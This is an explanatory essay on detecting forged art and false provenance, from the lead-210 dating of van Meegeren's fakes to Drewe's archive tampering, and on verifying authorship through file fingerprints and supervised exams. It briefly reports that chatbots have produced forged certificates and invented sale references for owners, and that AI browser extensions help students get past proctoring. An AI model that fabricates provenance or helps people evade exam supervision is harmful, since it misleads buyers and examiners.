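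Painters have used white lead for more than 2,000 years. The lead comes from ore that contains a little uranium, which decays through a long series of other elements. One of these is radium-226, which has a half-life of 1,600 years, meaning that half of any quantity decays in that time. Lead-210 comes later in the series and has a half-life of only 22 years. In the ore, new lead-210 forms as fast as the old decays. Keisch (1970), in *The Mysterious Box*, a booklet for young readers, compares the series to lakes joined by waterfalls, where each lake stays full as long as water keeps arriving from the one above.

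Smelting usually removes 90 to 95% of the radium with the waste, but the lead-210 stays because it is chemically lead. With little radium left to produce more, the lead-210 decays by half every 22 years until it is only as radioactive as the remaining radium. The lead-210 is therefore much more radioactive than the radium in fresh white lead, but about equally radioactive in white lead more than a century or so old.

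In symbols, let *P* be the activity of the lead-210 today, *R* the activity of the radium and *P*₀ the activity of the lead-210 when the lead left the smelter. Radium decays so slowly that *R* hardly changes over a few centuries. The excess of lead-210 over radium halves every 22 years, so after *t* years

*P* − *R* = (*P*₀ − *R*) ÷ 2^(*t*/22)

and therefore

*P*₀ = *R* + (*P* − *R*) × 2^(*t*/22)

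A laboratory can measure *P* and *R* from about 20 milligrams of paint. (In practice it measures polonium-210, a product of lead-210 that soon decays at the same rate and is easier to count.) *P*₀ is unknown because nobody measured it at the time. Keisch, Feller and colleagues (1967) analysed a dozen ores and found activities from almost nothing up to 170 disintegrations per minute per gram of lead, a range too wide for the equation to give a painting's age. But an analyst can assume an age, calculate the *P*₀ it requires, and ask whether any real lead could have been that radioactive.

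That paper illustrated the method on two imaginary paintings. Tests on suspect paintings followed, and a further article in Science, *Dating works of art through their natural radioactivity* (1968), covered improvements and applications. A university handout, *The Van Meegeren Art Forgeries*, gives the readings for *Emmaus* as 8.5 for polonium-210 and 0.8 for radium-226. If the picture were 300 years old, the excess of 7.7 would have halved 13.6 times, shrinking by a factor of about 12,700, so the starting activity would have been about 98,050. Other assumed ages give very different starting activities.

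| Assumed age of the lead in *Emmaus* | Starting activity required (disintegrations per minute per gram of lead) |
|---|---|
| 30 years | 21 |
| 100 years | 181 |
| 150 years | 870 |
| 200 years | 4,200 |
| 300 years | 98,050 |

Keisch and colleagues had calculated starting activities for some 68 samples of lead and white lead. The most common value was about 16, and the highest were between 100 and 200. By their conversion, an activity of 98,050 would require an ore that was roughly 10% uranium, but the most uranium-rich lead ores they knew of contained only a few percent. The handout sets its limit at 30,000 to allow for such rare ores, and the value for *Emmaus* is still more than three times that limit. If the painting were 30 years old, as van Meegeren's confession implies, its starting activity would have been 21, which is ordinary.

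The table's evidence is weaker for an age of 100 years. That age requires 181, which is high but within the range of real samples, so these readings alone could not exclude a forger of the 1860s. But nobody was proposing such a forger. The dispute was between Vermeer and van Meegeren, and the margin on that question is very large.

Gypsum, a common ingredient of the layer under the paint, lowers the radium reading and so makes old paint look modern. In a trial by Keisch and colleagues, 10% gypsum cut the apparent radium to about a quarter. If *Emmaus* were old, its true radium reading would be about 8.5, and that much gypsum would lower it to about 2, not to the 0.8 measured. *The Washing of the Feet*, another of the pictures in the handout, had readings of 12.6 for polonium and 0.26 for radium, a ratio of almost fifty to one. *Woman Reading Music*, an unsold practice piece that van Meegeren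 made before *Emmaus*, had similar readings of 10.3 and 0.3. In tests on paint of known date, all ten samples from the eighteenth century or earlier had polonium and radium levels that agreed within the margin of error, and Keisch later wrote that hundreds of samples had fitted the rule.

### Old lead and fresh oil

Two other pictures in the handout passed. *Lace Maker* gave 1.5 and 1.4, and *Laughing Girl* 5.5 and 6.0. The test dates the smelting of the lead rather than the painting, so these results don't prove that the pictures are genuine. Keisch and colleagues also tested a sixteenth-century English pipe and a piece of Roman lead, and both had almost no radioactivity left. A forger who made white lead from an old pipe could probably pass this test with a new picture. A failure is therefore strong evidence of forgery, while a pass is much weaker evidence of authenticity, as with the watermarks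 that some models leave in text. Keisch and colleagues also warned that forgeries tend to improve as forgers learn about new methods of examination.

Laboratory methods are also improving, and geochemists now compare the proportions of lead's stable isotopes, which vary with the source of the ore. *New technique uncovers the history of a painting through the paint used* (Sundaresan and Intagliata, 2021) describes this as a new line of evidence for dating Dutch paintings of the 1600s, and *Vermeer in the lab* (VU Amsterdam, 2025) reports its use on samples from eight Vermeers. Lead from an old pipe of unknown origin might not match the lead that Delft painters were buying in a given decade.

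Another test dates the oil instead of the lead. Nuclear explosions in the mid-twentieth century sharply raised the amount of carbon-14 in the air, and so in plants that grew afterwards, including those used to make painters' oils. Artnet News' *The Nuclear Bomb Tests of the 1940s Can Help Identify Forged Paintings* describes a picture with a claimed date of 1866. Researchers took a speck of paint less than a millimetre across, found far too much carbon-14 in the binder for that date, and concluded that the painter had probably worked in the late 1950s or the mid-1980s. Both dates are possible because the level in the air rose and then fell, passing the same value twice. A forger can buy an old canvas, as Van Meegeren did, and find old lead, but usable oil from the right century is much harder to find.

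These tests blur the line between inspecting a product and documenting a process. The resin in *Emmaus* got there while van Meegeren was working, so it is evidence produced during the work, but anyone with the finished picture can find it. A finished painting retains more of this evidence than a finished text does, and a forger must take more trouble to change it. Schnell's limit on detectors applies to whatever the inspector can examine, and a painting gives an inspector far more to examine than a string of words does.

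### What a file keeps

Ana's 1,500-word essay, saved as plain text, is a list of about 9,000 numbers, one for each letter, space or punctuation mark. The number for "e" is the same whether she typed it, pasted it or had a model produce it. The numbers don't record when the text was written. The date a computer displays beside the file is not part of the text, and a user can change it in seconds. *Marcel Duchamp and the Museum of Forgery*, an artist's essay, calls it a "deceptively simple fact" that copies of digital files are identical to their originals. Unlike a painting, the text has no layers under its surface for a laboratory to examine.

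A text may retain a few traces of how it was produced. Curly quotation marks or an unusual kind of space can suggest that somebody pasted a passage from a web page or another program. But typing habits and harmless software produce the same characters, and a single search-and-replace removes them, whereas Van Meegeren needed four years to disguise his paint. Apart from these traces, a text offers only the choice and order of its words, which detectors already examine.

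Other formats keep more evidence of how a work was made. A word-processor document may carry the kind of metadata that ended Orélien's relationship with his publisher. An illustrator's working file can hold the rough sketch, the line drawing and the colours on separate layers. A raw photograph stores the camera sensor's readings before software processes them. Tiny differences between the sensor's pixels also leave a faint pattern that an examiner can compare with other pictures from the same camera.

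These traces resemble the white lead, including its weakness, which is that a genuine component can support a false claim, as an old pipe would. A person could trace a generated picture by hand, call the tracing a preliminary sketch and put it on the bottom layer. Someone else could photograph a generated image on a good screen and get a genuine camera raw file of something that never happened. The fake may still have flaws, such as a sketch that fits the final picture too exactly. Asking for the layered file makes cheating harder, while accepting an exported image or a plain text file instead discards the best evidence.

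### If nobody can see the difference

Koestler, whom Dutton quotes, thought that if nobody can distinguish a copy from the original, anyone who still prefers the original is confused or a snob. If he was right, people who want certificates of human work are asking for something that should not matter to them. Dutton's collection *The Forger's art* (1983) includes three philosophers' replies to the question of whether the difference should matter.

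In "Art and Authenticity", Nelson Goodman imagines a Rembrandt beside a copy that he cannot tell from it by looking. He argues that knowing which is which matters to him even now, because it is evidence that there may be a difference he can learn to see, makes his present looking a kind of training, and changes what he looks for. His best example is van Meegeren's fake Vermeers. Each fake accepted as a Vermeer made the next one look more plausible, and once scholars had removed the fakes, even fairly casual viewers could tell the two groups apart. Sherri Irvin's *Forgery and Aesthetic Understanding* adds that the harm from an undetected forgery extends well beyond the work itself, because people rely on accepted works and on experts to learn how to judge art.

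The fakes may also look so bad today partly because viewers know they are fakes. People who criticised a real Monet because they believed an AI had made it were also sure they could see its faults. Only a test with unlabelled pictures could separate the effect of the label from that of a better-trained eye.

Goodman's argument depends on a difference that someone might eventually see. With two paintings, he can always say that nobody knows what a future viewer will notice. Two identical text files have no difference to notice, so the argument does not apply to them. Goodman accepts this, because he holds that any correctly spelled copy of a poem is as much the poem as the manuscript is. A copy of a known text therefore cannot be a forgery in his sense, but someone can still put a false author's name on a new text. His three reasons do not explain what would be wrong with that if the words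 were the same.

Alfred Lessing's "What Is Wrong with a Forgery?", which appeared before Goodman's essay, starts from *Emmaus*. Nothing visible about the picture changed when van Meegeren confessed, so if it was beautiful in 1938, it was still beautiful in 1945. According to Lessing, it lacks originality, because Vermeer worked out a new way of painting and van Meegeren followed it nearly three centuries later. That is a fact about the history of art rather than about how good the picture is to look at. On this view, a perfect copy is exactly as beautiful as the original, but its maker deserves less credit. Lessing's account would also give a reader who only wants to enjoy a novel no reason to ask who or what wrote it.

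Dutton thinks this draws the line in the wrong place. In his example, a listener named Smith is thrilled by the speed and control of a new Liszt recording until a friend tells him that the pianist played at practice tempo and engineers sped up the tape. The recording sounds the same, but Smith's enthusiasm disappears. Dutton argues that this is reasonable, because Smith was admiring something he thought a person had done with ten fingers. He holds that every work of art is a performance in this respect, even a painting nobody watched being made, because we judge it partly by how the artist dealt with a problem. In fifteenth-century Italy, for example, convention required a red robe and a blue cloak for the Madonna. Someone who does not know this can enjoy the colours in a painting by Perugino but will miss how he dealt with this requirement. In Dutton's view, a forgery misrepresents what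 its maker achieved.

This view is compatible with exact copies, since two identical recordings can represent different achievements. It is also compatible with the use of machines. Dutton says he would not object to speeded-up recordings if the engineers received credit, and he expects that Smith might come to admire their skill. He would object to a machine-made novel with a person's name on it, but not if it were honestly labeled.

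Lessing and Dutton both accept that van Meegeren achieved less than Vermeer, and disagree only about whether that is part of the picture's aesthetic value. A publisher or a school doesn't need to settle that question. But Dutton's view also raises the practical question of how much of a work's history belongs to the achievement. It clearly matters whether Ana wrote her own sentences. Whether it also matters that a model suggested the outline depends on what people expect from an essay, and Dutton says such expectations change with technology.

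Dutton's argument is also stronger for some kinds of work than for others. Few people read a bus timetable as anyone's achievement, and many readers may treat a thriller much the same way. A student sitting an examination, an example Dutton uses only to explain the word "performance", is at the other extreme. The examiner wants the essay only as evidence of what the student can do.

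## Ownership papers and how forgers supplied them

A buyer cannot watch Vermeer paint the way an examiner can watch a student write, and usually has to rely on documents to learn about a picture's past. Van Meegeren offered little more than a story about an owner in Italy whom he could not name. Buyers of modern art tend to expect a bill of sale, a gallery's label on the back of the canvas or an entry in an old exhibition catalogue, all of which can be checked without expertise in painting. For about ten years from the mid-1980s, the London fraudster John Drewe supplied such papers for pictures that had little else to suggest they were genuine.

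### Drewe and the archives

John Myatt, who painted the pictures, had been openly selling imitations of modern artists as "genuine fakes" for £250 each when Drewe found him. Houghton (2003), writing as head of the Tate's library and archive, describes the fraud in *Art libraries as a source of false provenance*. Myatt used modern household paint, and his technique stayed just as sloppy after Drewe began selling his paintings as works by Alberto Giacometti, Ben Nicholson and others. *From Artifice to Artefact* (2016), by a curator at the Victoria and Albert Museum in London, puts the number of paintings at more than 200.

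To forge a bill of sale, Drewe first asked an archive for a photocopy of a document on a dealer's headed paper from about the right year, which was a legitimate request. He typed the details of an invented sale on an old typewriter, pasted them under the letterhead, and sometimes pasted in the archive's stamp. Then he photocopied the result, so the buyer received what looked like a copy of a document in a national collection. To make the copy more convincing, Drewe could also have a rubber stamp made and mark it in fresh ink.

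A copy like this fails once somebody asks to see the original, so Drewe supplied originals with his more ambitious forgeries. He offered the Tate two forged Roger Bissière paintings, which it declined because they weren't good enough. He then gave the Tate Archive £20,000 towards cataloguing. Houghton presumes that he wanted special status as a donor and wanted staff to speed up cataloguing of the papers he needed access to.

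The archive's reading room held at most five researchers, who sat close together a few feet from a member of staff. A photograph of a forged Giacometti nevertheless ended up in a bound album of works that the Hanover Gallery had handled in the 1950s, and Houghton was still baffled by how it got there. Part of the explanation must be that staff were watching for theft, since librarians rarely think about readers adding material. Drewe also replaced whole exhibition catalogues with forged ones, at least two in the Tate Library and at least one in the National Art Library at the V&A. He rusted the staples and stained the pages of the V&A's copy to make it look old. Police later found a clean copy at his home.

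The false records soon reached the salerooms. When Phillips auctioned a supposed Nicholson gouache of a cockerel in 1993, its catalogue cited the Tate's records. The Art Newspaper's *The Modernist fakes mountain* (1999) quotes Sotheby's as saying that it had offered Drewe's pictures on the basis of "very convincing documentation", had examined archive material where possible, and had consulted outside experts. These safeguards were not independent, because Drewe had tampered with the archives and the papers influenced the experts. When one Nicholson specialist who doubted a picture saw its documents, he decided he must be mistaken. He could equally have doubted the documents because of the picture.

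Drewe also invented a firm that buyers could consult, Art Research Associates. An American buyer, Armand Bartos, had paid $175,000 for a Giacometti nude that appeared in one of the forged catalogues. Drewe steered him to the firm, which authenticated the picture for a fee.

People who examined the pictures closely caught some of the fakes. The London dealer Adrian Mibus paid £32,500 for an abstract attributed to Nicolas de Staël, grew suspicious, and took it to the painter's widow, who declared it a fake. Drewe offered Mibus some Graham Sutherlands instead, but they were also fakes. The Giacometti Association in Paris had noticed both dubious works and dubious papers. At the Tate, the archivist Jennifer Booth could not find the originals of documents that dealers had received as copies. Misfiling or theft seemed the most likely explanation until she began to suspect that the originals had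 never existed. Nobody acted on her reports at first because no concrete evidence connected Drewe with the forgeries.

The concrete evidence came from a second copy of one of the catalogues Drewe had replaced, which he did not know the National Art Library owned. The genuine copy listed one Giacometti and had no illustrations, while the forged one listed three and illustrated one of Myatt's. Titles can also reveal a swap. V&A's *Forged exhibition catalogue produced by John Drewe*, a museum record, shows that Drewe's version of an O'Hana Gallery catalogue reworded the exhibition's title and gave the opening date as 14 April, a day too early.

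Drewe received a six-year sentence in 1999. Detectives had traced more than sixty fakes by then and feared that at least 110 others were still in circulation. The false entries could have outlasted the paintings, since a researcher who found the Hanover album thirty years later would have had no particular reason to doubt it.

### A statue with forged letters

The J. Paul Getty Museum in California also accepted photocopies. In September 1983 it received, on approval, a marble statue of a naked youth, about two metres high and in seven pieces. Sculptors in Greece carved many such figures, known as kouroi, in the sixth century BC, but few survive in such good condition. The dealer, Gianfranco Becchina, supplied copies of letters that suggested a Geneva doctor, Jean Lauffenburger, had owned the statue since about 1930. One letter, dated 1952, appeared to come from Ernst Langlotz, a leading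 scholar of early Greek sculpture. *Getty Kouros* (Brodie, 2012) reports that more than thirty experts inspected the statue before the museum approved the purchase, for $9.5 million, in January 1985.

When the museum later asked for the original letters, it learned that they had disappeared. Marion True, its antiquities curator, describes the investigation in *The Getty Kouros Colloquium* (J. Paul Getty Museum and Museum of Cycladic Art, 1993). A German specialist in typewriters and postal codes found that the photocopies were composites of other documents. The Langlotz letter of 1952 carried a postal code that did not exist until 1972. The archaeologist David Gill notes on his blog, Looting Matters (2008), that another letter, dated 1955 and supposedly from a craftsman whom Lauffenburger had consulted about repairs, listed a bank account opened only in 1963.

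The forged letters are no longer evidence that the kouros came from a Swiss collection, but they are poor evidence that the statue itself is a forgery. A forger needs a false history for a new statue, and so does a smuggler who has just dug up an old one. Chasing Aphrodite, the website that published *A Damage Assessment at the Getty Finds Forgery, Fraud and Fabricated Histories*, also published an internal Getty paper from April 1984 in which the museum's acting antiquities curator estimated that "probably 95%" of antiquities on the market had come to light within the previous three years. If, to take an extreme case, every fake and that 95% of the genuine pieces came with forged papers, someone who had thought the kouros equally likely to be real or fake should raise their estimate that it was fake from 50% to about 51% on learning about the letters.

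The case for the statue's authenticity then depended on the stone. The Getty had bought the statue largely because of a test on its surface. The marble is dolomite, which contains magnesium, and the surface seemed to have lost its magnesium through a process that scientists believed took centuries and could not be faked. Later analysis showed that the crust was mostly calcium oxalate, which forms when dolomite reacts with oxalic acid. Lichens produce this acid, but forgers also use it to clean stone. At about the same time, researchers showed that magnesium can be removed artificially.

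In 1990 the scholar Jeffrey Spier found a kouros torso that was certainly fake and looked disturbingly similar to the Getty's kouros. Dealers gossiped that one forger in Rome had carved both from the same block. The Getty bought the torso to compare them, and True writes that the staff were now prepared to prove their own statue a fake, but they couldn't. The marble came from different blocks and probably from different quarries. The torso bore the marks of power tools, while the kouros had no tool marks inconsistent with ancient carving. Jerry Podany describes more than 200 attempts to reproduce the surface with acids, soils, clays and plant extracts, none of which matched it under magnification. Radiocarbon dating gave the crust an age of several thousand years, but crusts that the laboratory had just made with oxalic acid gave similar ages, so the result was not good evidence that the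 statue was ancient.

The statue's style didn't settle the question either. The hair resembles that of very early kouroi and the feet resemble much later ones, so the parallels span most of a century. Brunilde Ridgway, who defended the statue, complained that critics assumed the forger had copied any detail with a parallel and made a mistake in any detail without one. Such reasoning is the reverse of Bredius's about *Emmaus*, and just as impossible to refute. Nineteen invited experts met in Athens in 1992 and failed to agree.

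For years the museum's label for the kouros read "Greek, about 530 B.C. or modern forgery", with a question mark in some versions. The statue went into storage in 2018. Looting Matters' *The Getty kouros* (2018) quotes a Los Angeles Times report in which the museum's director, Timothy Potts, said that scholarly opinion now leaned against the statue's authenticity but that the museum had not downgraded it to a forgery. Artsy reports that Potts told the New York Times, "It's fake". The technical evidence made public so far does not justify that much certainty.

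The Getty had reason to be suspicious before it paid for the kouros. In June 1984, seven months before the museum approved the purchase, the acting curator sent the director a confidential memo about Jiri Frel, the curator who had brought in the statue and had since left abruptly. According to Chasing Aphrodite, Frel and friendly dealers had invented European collections to disguise objects fresh from illegal digs. A museum's records normally make a dealer's story more credible, but Frel had kept the Getty's records while inventing such stories himself.

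The former museum director Thomas Hoving writes in Artnet's *Artful Tom, a Memoir* that the sale contract also allowed the Getty to reclaim its money if Becchina's facts about the provenance were inaccurate. Such a guarantee can be more useful than another certificate if the buyer is willing to use it.

### Collectors nobody could ask

Wolfgang Beltracchi, a German forger of early twentieth-century painters, relied on his wife's family for a false ownership history. She and her sister said they had inherited pictures from their grandfather, Werner Jägers, who had bought them from the dealer Alfred Flechtheim. The Jägers collection was invented, but both men were real. Reporter-Forum, a German journalism archive, records that Jägers was an industrialist who died in 1992. Flechtheim had died in exile in 1937 and his collection had been dispersed, so nobody would expect his records to be complete.

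Journal CHC's *When a Piece of Paper Is Worth Millions* describes a photograph that a family used as proof of ownership. It appeared to show the grandmother in front of her pictures, but the woman was Beltracchi's wife, photographed with a camera from the 1930s. The photograph showed real canvases on a real wall, but the name and date given for it were false.

Beltracchi also stuck false Flechtheim labels on the backs of pictures and invented a second collection under the name of Knops. Christie's cited the Knops collection when it sold a supposed André Derain for £2 million in 2007, The Art Newspaper reports. Beltracchi also borrowed real history for some of his pictures. He took the title of *Red Picture with Horses*, supposedly by Heinrich Campendonk, from a genuine old catalogue that had listed a now-lost painting without illustrating it. But a laboratory found that the picture contained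 titanium white, which artists could not yet buy in 1914, when it was supposedly painted. In 2011 a court sentenced Beltracchi to six years for forging 14 works, and he later said he had imitated around 50 artists.

Other forgers invented both the collection and its owner. A letter dated 1972 described a German-born American, James Brennerman, who owned 748 works by Jackson Pollock, about two-thirds as many as the standard catalogue of Pollock's work lists. The International Foundation for Art Research could find no record of Brennerman's life or death in Germany or the United States. Photographs of his supposed Chicago mansion combined a castle in Milan, a Bavarian church and a fountain in Madrid.

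From the 1990s, the dealer Glafira Rosales brought paintings to Knoedler, one of New York's oldest galleries, as the work of Pollock, Mark Rothko and other Abstract Expressionists. She said they belonged to a collector who insisted on anonymity. Pei-Shen Qian, a painter living in Queens, had made the paintings. Knoedler closed in 2011, and Rosales pleaded guilty in a federal court in 2013.

An invented owner is harder to disprove if they are unnamed, because a failed search is also what one would expect if the owner were real and valued privacy. Investigators could refute claims in Brennerman's biography, but a buyer at Knoedler had nothing to look up. Some real collectors do want privacy, but they only need to keep their names from the public. An independent lawyer could meet such a collector, see the evidence of purchase and confirm it without publishing the name. If the seller refuses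 even that, the collector should not count as evidence.

### A typeface from 2001

Sotheby's caught a more recent forger before any sale. In October 2022 Andrew Crowley, a courier-company director from near Bristol, asked the auction house to sell three stone figures, supposedly from the Greek Cyclades and at least 3,000 years old. He said he had inherited them from his grandfather and supplied invoices dated 1976. Sotheby's specialists noticed inconsistencies in both the figures and the papers, and its lawyers contacted the police.

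The Metropolitan Police's *Fraudster sentenced after investigation by Met's Art and Antiques Unit* reports that the invoices imitated typewriting but were printed on a modern printer. Detectives traced the typeface's designer to the United States and, with the FBI's help, obtained a statement that nobody had used it before 2001. The dealer's embossed logo had been made with a pen or an artist's tool. Pryor (2026), in *Man jailed as Sotheby’s due diligence foils antiquities fraud*, adds that the invoices named a real London dealer, K.J. Hewett, who had worked with Sotheby's in earlier decades, and that no John Crowley was registered at the address on them in 1976.

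Crowley pleaded guilty to fraud and in May 2026 received a two-year sentence, suspended for two years. The case depended on the forged ownership papers. Police believe that the figures are modern replicas, but the judge seems to have accepted that Crowley thought they were ancient. If so, he forged evidence for something he believed to be true. A novelist who has no drafts might be tempted to forge some after being accused of using AI. If anyone discovered the forgery, few publishers would go on to consider whether the novelist had written the book anyway.

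The wrong postal code, the unopened bank account and the typeface are all anachronisms. The American dealer Eric Spoutz made similar mistakes. He typed letters on old paper with a vintage typewriter, but put a ZIP code on a letter supposedly written four years before the United States introduced ZIP codes. He also used matching type for letters from two businesses in different states, supposedly written three decades apart. Forgers make such errors because they have imperfect knowledge of the period they imitate, and often only a specialist can spot the errors.

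This kind of check is much weaker for new work. Someone who claims to have written a novel last winter and fabricates the drafts this month can use the same laptop and fonts they would have used then. A careless forger might still leave a software version or file date that doesn't fit, but a gap of a few months leaves fewer chances for such mistakes than a gap of a quarter of a century.

Language models have also made forged papers easier to write. ArtDependence's *Frauders use AI to make Fake Art seem Real* (2025) summarises a Financial Times report in which insurance brokers at Marsh describe forged invoices, valuations and certificates of authenticity made with chatbots. Wilkins's *AI Is a Godsend for Criminals Forging Fake Art* recounts a case from that report in which an insurance adjuster received dozens of convincing certificates for a collection of paintings and concluded from clues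 in the metadata that the whole collection was fake. Another adjuster feared that it might soon be impossible to tell from the wording alone that a document needed investigating. These are a few professionals' accounts, without figures, so they don't show how common the practice is.

Some of the owners were honest. They had asked a chatbot to look for a work's history, and it had produced references to sales or catalogues that never existed. An owner who believes such a reference will repeat it sincerely, so the owner's manner is no guide to whether the claim is true.

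### What a digital record would need

Most of these frauds used more than one method, but it helps to separate the methods because each calls for a different protection. In the table, "fingerprint" means a cryptographic hash, a short code that anyone can compute from a file and that changes if the file does.

| How the papers failed | Example | What exposed it | What a digital record would need |
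|---|---|---|---|
| False entry in a trusted store | Drewe's swapped catalogues | A second copy | A fingerprint of each item on arrival, held by several independent parties |
| Real document attached to a false object | Beltracchi's "Campendonk" | A pigment test | A fingerprint of the exact work in every document about it |
| Invented origin | The Brennerman collection | A search for the collector | Confirmation from a source that the seller does not control |
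| Conflicted or captured certifier | Art Research Associates | The Giacometti Association's examination | Verified identity, disclosed fees and ties, and a way to withdraw certificates |
| Copy accepted without asking the source | The Lauffenburger letters | A request for the originals, then expert examination | A direct check with whoever issued it |

Fingerprints would work well against Drewe's substitutions. If the National Art Library had scanned its catalogues when they arrived and stored the scans' fingerprints elsewhere, anyone could later have compared a suspicious catalogue with its original scan and used the fingerprint to check that the scan was unaltered. For a digital file, the comparison is automatic. But a fingerprint only protects material as it was when it entered the store. Houghton thinks it conceivable that somebody tampered with some of the material before the libraries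 acquired it, and in that case the system would have preserved the forgery.

The same limit applies to a manuscript. A writer can file a draft's fingerprint with an outside service, which adds the date. This record shows that the draft existed by that date, which would have answered Boréal's complaint that it could not verify anything about Orélien's novel before September 2025. It doesn't show who wrote the draft. That would take evidence of the writing process, such as a signed digital log, which has weaknesses of its own.

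Matching a document to a work is easier for files than it was for paintings. An old catalogue entry might give only a title and a size, and Beltracchi could paint something to fit, but nobody can practically write a different essay that matches a modern cryptographic fingerprint. However, correcting even a comma changes the fingerprint completely, so a useful record has to link each version to the one before it. Otherwise, a genuine history of Ana's first draft could end up attached to an essay that a model rewrote.

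Dishonest certifiers are harder to protect against because they can follow every technical rule. Art Research Associates could have put a valid digital signature on its report. Notarised statements have the same weakness, since a notary can confirm that someone signed a statement but not that it is true. John Re, a Long Island man who sold forged Pollocks and de Koonings, had statements signed by a restorer's widow saying that her husband had owned the pictures. Journal CHC reports that her family came to suspect Re had exploited her fragile mental health.

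Asking the source also works only if the buyer finds its contact details independently. AP's *Florida art dealer gets nearly 4 years in prison* (2026) reports on Leslie Roberts, a Miami dealer who sold fake Andy Warhols with false invoices and claimed they came straight from the Warhol foundation. An accomplice posed as an employee of a New York auction company and authenticated them. A buyer who called a number Roberts supplied might well have reached the accomplice. The buyer could instead have looked up the foundation and asked whether it had sold Roberts the works. Similarly, a code on a forged certificate can lead to a forged website, so anyone checking a certificate needs to find the issuer's address independently.

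## Watching the work being done

Van Meegeren had no honest ownership records to show the Dutch authorities in 1945, because he had invented the family that supposedly owned his Vermeers. To support his confession that he had forged them, he painted *Jesus among the Doctors*, a new composition in Vermeer's manner, while reporters and court-appointed witnesses watched between July and December. According to Time's *Art*, a report from that September, art experts had laughed at the confession but were stupefied as the picture took shape. The Dutch government's information service declared that there could be "no doubt" he had painted the seven disputed pictures.

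The witnesses could vouch for the picture they had watched him paint. They had also learned that he was capable of work like the other seven, which made his confession more believable. But a man who can imitate Vermeer may also have sold a real Vermeer, and another painter may have had the same skill. The new picture was also an imperfect test of ability. Time remarked in 1946 that it looked unlike Vermeer's cool, clean interiors, though it reminded experts of one of Vermeer's few religious paintings.

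The information service also had a better kind of evidence, which concerned *Emmaus* itself. Christ's chair in the painting matched a chair in van Meegeren's studio. This links the painting to the studio only loosely, since he could have bought the chair because it looked like the one in a famous painting.

Jean Decoen, a Brussels art expert and restorer, argued in a 1951 book that *Emmaus* and a *Last Supper* were genuine Vermeers and that van Meegeren had used them as models for his forgeries. Watching van Meegeren paint could not refute this theory, because the theory also implied that he could paint a good imitation. Daniel van Beuningen, who owned the *Last Supper*, sued the chemist Paul Coremans for calling it a fake, and van Beuningen's heirs continued the case after his death. In 1958 Coremans produced a photograph of a hunting scene that matched the picture X-rays had found beneath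 the *Last Supper*. A witness confirmed that van Meegeren had bought the hunting scene in 1940. Vermeer could not have painted over a picture that was still visible in the twentieth century, and the court found for Coremans.

### What an exam says about homework

Suppose Ana's school doubts that she wrote her take-home library essay herself, so it has her write another in a supervised room, on a question she hasn't seen. She writes it well. The school now has good evidence that she wrote the second essay. It also knows that she could have written the first, but not that she did, because able students sometimes use a model too, perhaps because they have other deadlines.

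An example with invented numbers shows how much the exam should change the school's view. Suppose the school first thinks Ana is equally likely to have written the homework herself or used a model. Suppose also that 90% of students who write their own homework write well under supervision, compared with 50% of those who use a model. Ana's good exam essay then raises the probability that she wrote the homework from 50% to 64%. A poor one would have lowered it to 17%.

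A poor exam essay looks far more informative than a good one here only because the example assumes that honest students rarely write poorly under time pressure. If 30% of them do, a poor essay lowers the probability to about 38%, which doesn't justify an accusation. A school that needs a certificate would do better to certify the supervised essay instead of the homework.

Even a supervised essay is good evidence of authorship only if the question is new to the candidate. A candidate who knows the question in advance can memorise an AI model's answer and write it out in front of an invigilator, who will see nothing wrong.

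Supervision seems to change how people work. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analyses response times in ALEKS PPL, an online mathematics assessment, before and after the release of ChatGPT. It compares word problems, which a chatbot can readily answer, with graph problems, which were harder to give it. The time students spent on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 11.6% in unsupervised assessments but did not measurably change in supervised ones. A general loss of motivation should have affected both kinds of problem, so AI use is the more likely explanation. However, the result is an average, and a fast answer from one student could mean that the student is good at mathematics.

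### How supervision works and how people get round it

At an exam centre, staff check each candidate's face against an identity document, provide a desk or a restricted computer, and watch the room. In a remote exam, the candidate shows the document to a webcam, often turns the camera to show the room, and installs software that blocks other programs and records video, sound and computer activity. A person may watch live, or software may flag unusual behaviour for someone to review later.

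| Safeguard | What it should prevent | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Someone else taking the exam | A lookalike, an altered video image, or a helper who takes over after the check |
| Locked browser | Use of other programs | A second device, or a hidden workspace on the same computer |
| Camera and microphone | Notes, phones and other people | Help that stays out of view |
| Automated flags | Suspicious behaviour passing unnoticed | Calm cheating, and restless honesty |
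| Human review | Mistakes by the software | Missing footage, and reviewers who lose concentration |

AI tools have made off-screen help less necessary. *Detecting AI-Assisted Cheating in Online Exams through Behavior Analytics* (2025) describes browser extensions that read a question from the screen and answer it within seconds. A student using one doesn't have to look away or speak to anyone, so a camera may record nothing unusual. Nobody knows how many students use these tools.

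A centre controls the room and the computer, which makes most of these methods much harder but does not rule out impersonation or hidden equipment. Steve Addicott of Caveon, a test-security company, told FindLaw that cheating rings photograph both in-person and online exams with hidden cameras. Later candidates can then prepare answers to the leaked questions, which defeats the purpose of watching them write.

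Watching candidates take an exam also does not protect their results afterwards. Law School Academic Support Blog's *Can the Scores Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the former head of the office that oversees Arkansas's bar exam faced 65 charges of tampering with public records. Prosecutors allege that the official moved points between candidates from 2020 to 2025, raising some to the pass mark. No court has ruled on the charges. If they are true, candidates who had written their own answers under supervision still received false results.

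### Tests with known cheats

Measuring how well supervision catches cheating is difficult, because nobody knows how many cheats escaped. In *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (2021), Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues at the University of Twente in the Netherlands avoided this problem by running a mock exam in which they knew who was cheating. They paid 30 computer-science students to take it remotely, told six to cheat by any method they chose, and told five of the honest students to act nervously.

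Proctorio recorded video, sound and keyboard activity, compared each student with the group, and gave a suspicion score from 0 to 100. It flagged none of the 30 students, six of whom had cheated. Staff who did not know which students had cheated then checked the recordings, using Proctorio's scores to decide how closely to watch each one. They caught one cheat, whom the software had locked out several times for trying to switch screens, and wrongly suspected one honest student.

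Bergmans and colleagues estimate that the software's ability to detect cheats is "very close to zero". Its failure to flag any of the six cheats is not enough to show that, since a system that catches 39% of cheats would miss six in a row about one time in twenty. In a more persuasive test, the researchers adjusted Proctorio's settings knowing who had cheated. For three of the six, they found no combination that would put the student among the most suspicious fifth of the class.

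The experiment was a hard test for the software. The cheats knew a lot about computers, could plan together, and risked nothing if caught. The researchers had also asked them to focus on technical methods, because an earlier trial suggested that Proctorio could hardly detect paper notes. Current software may do better than the 2021 version, but cheats now have better tools too.

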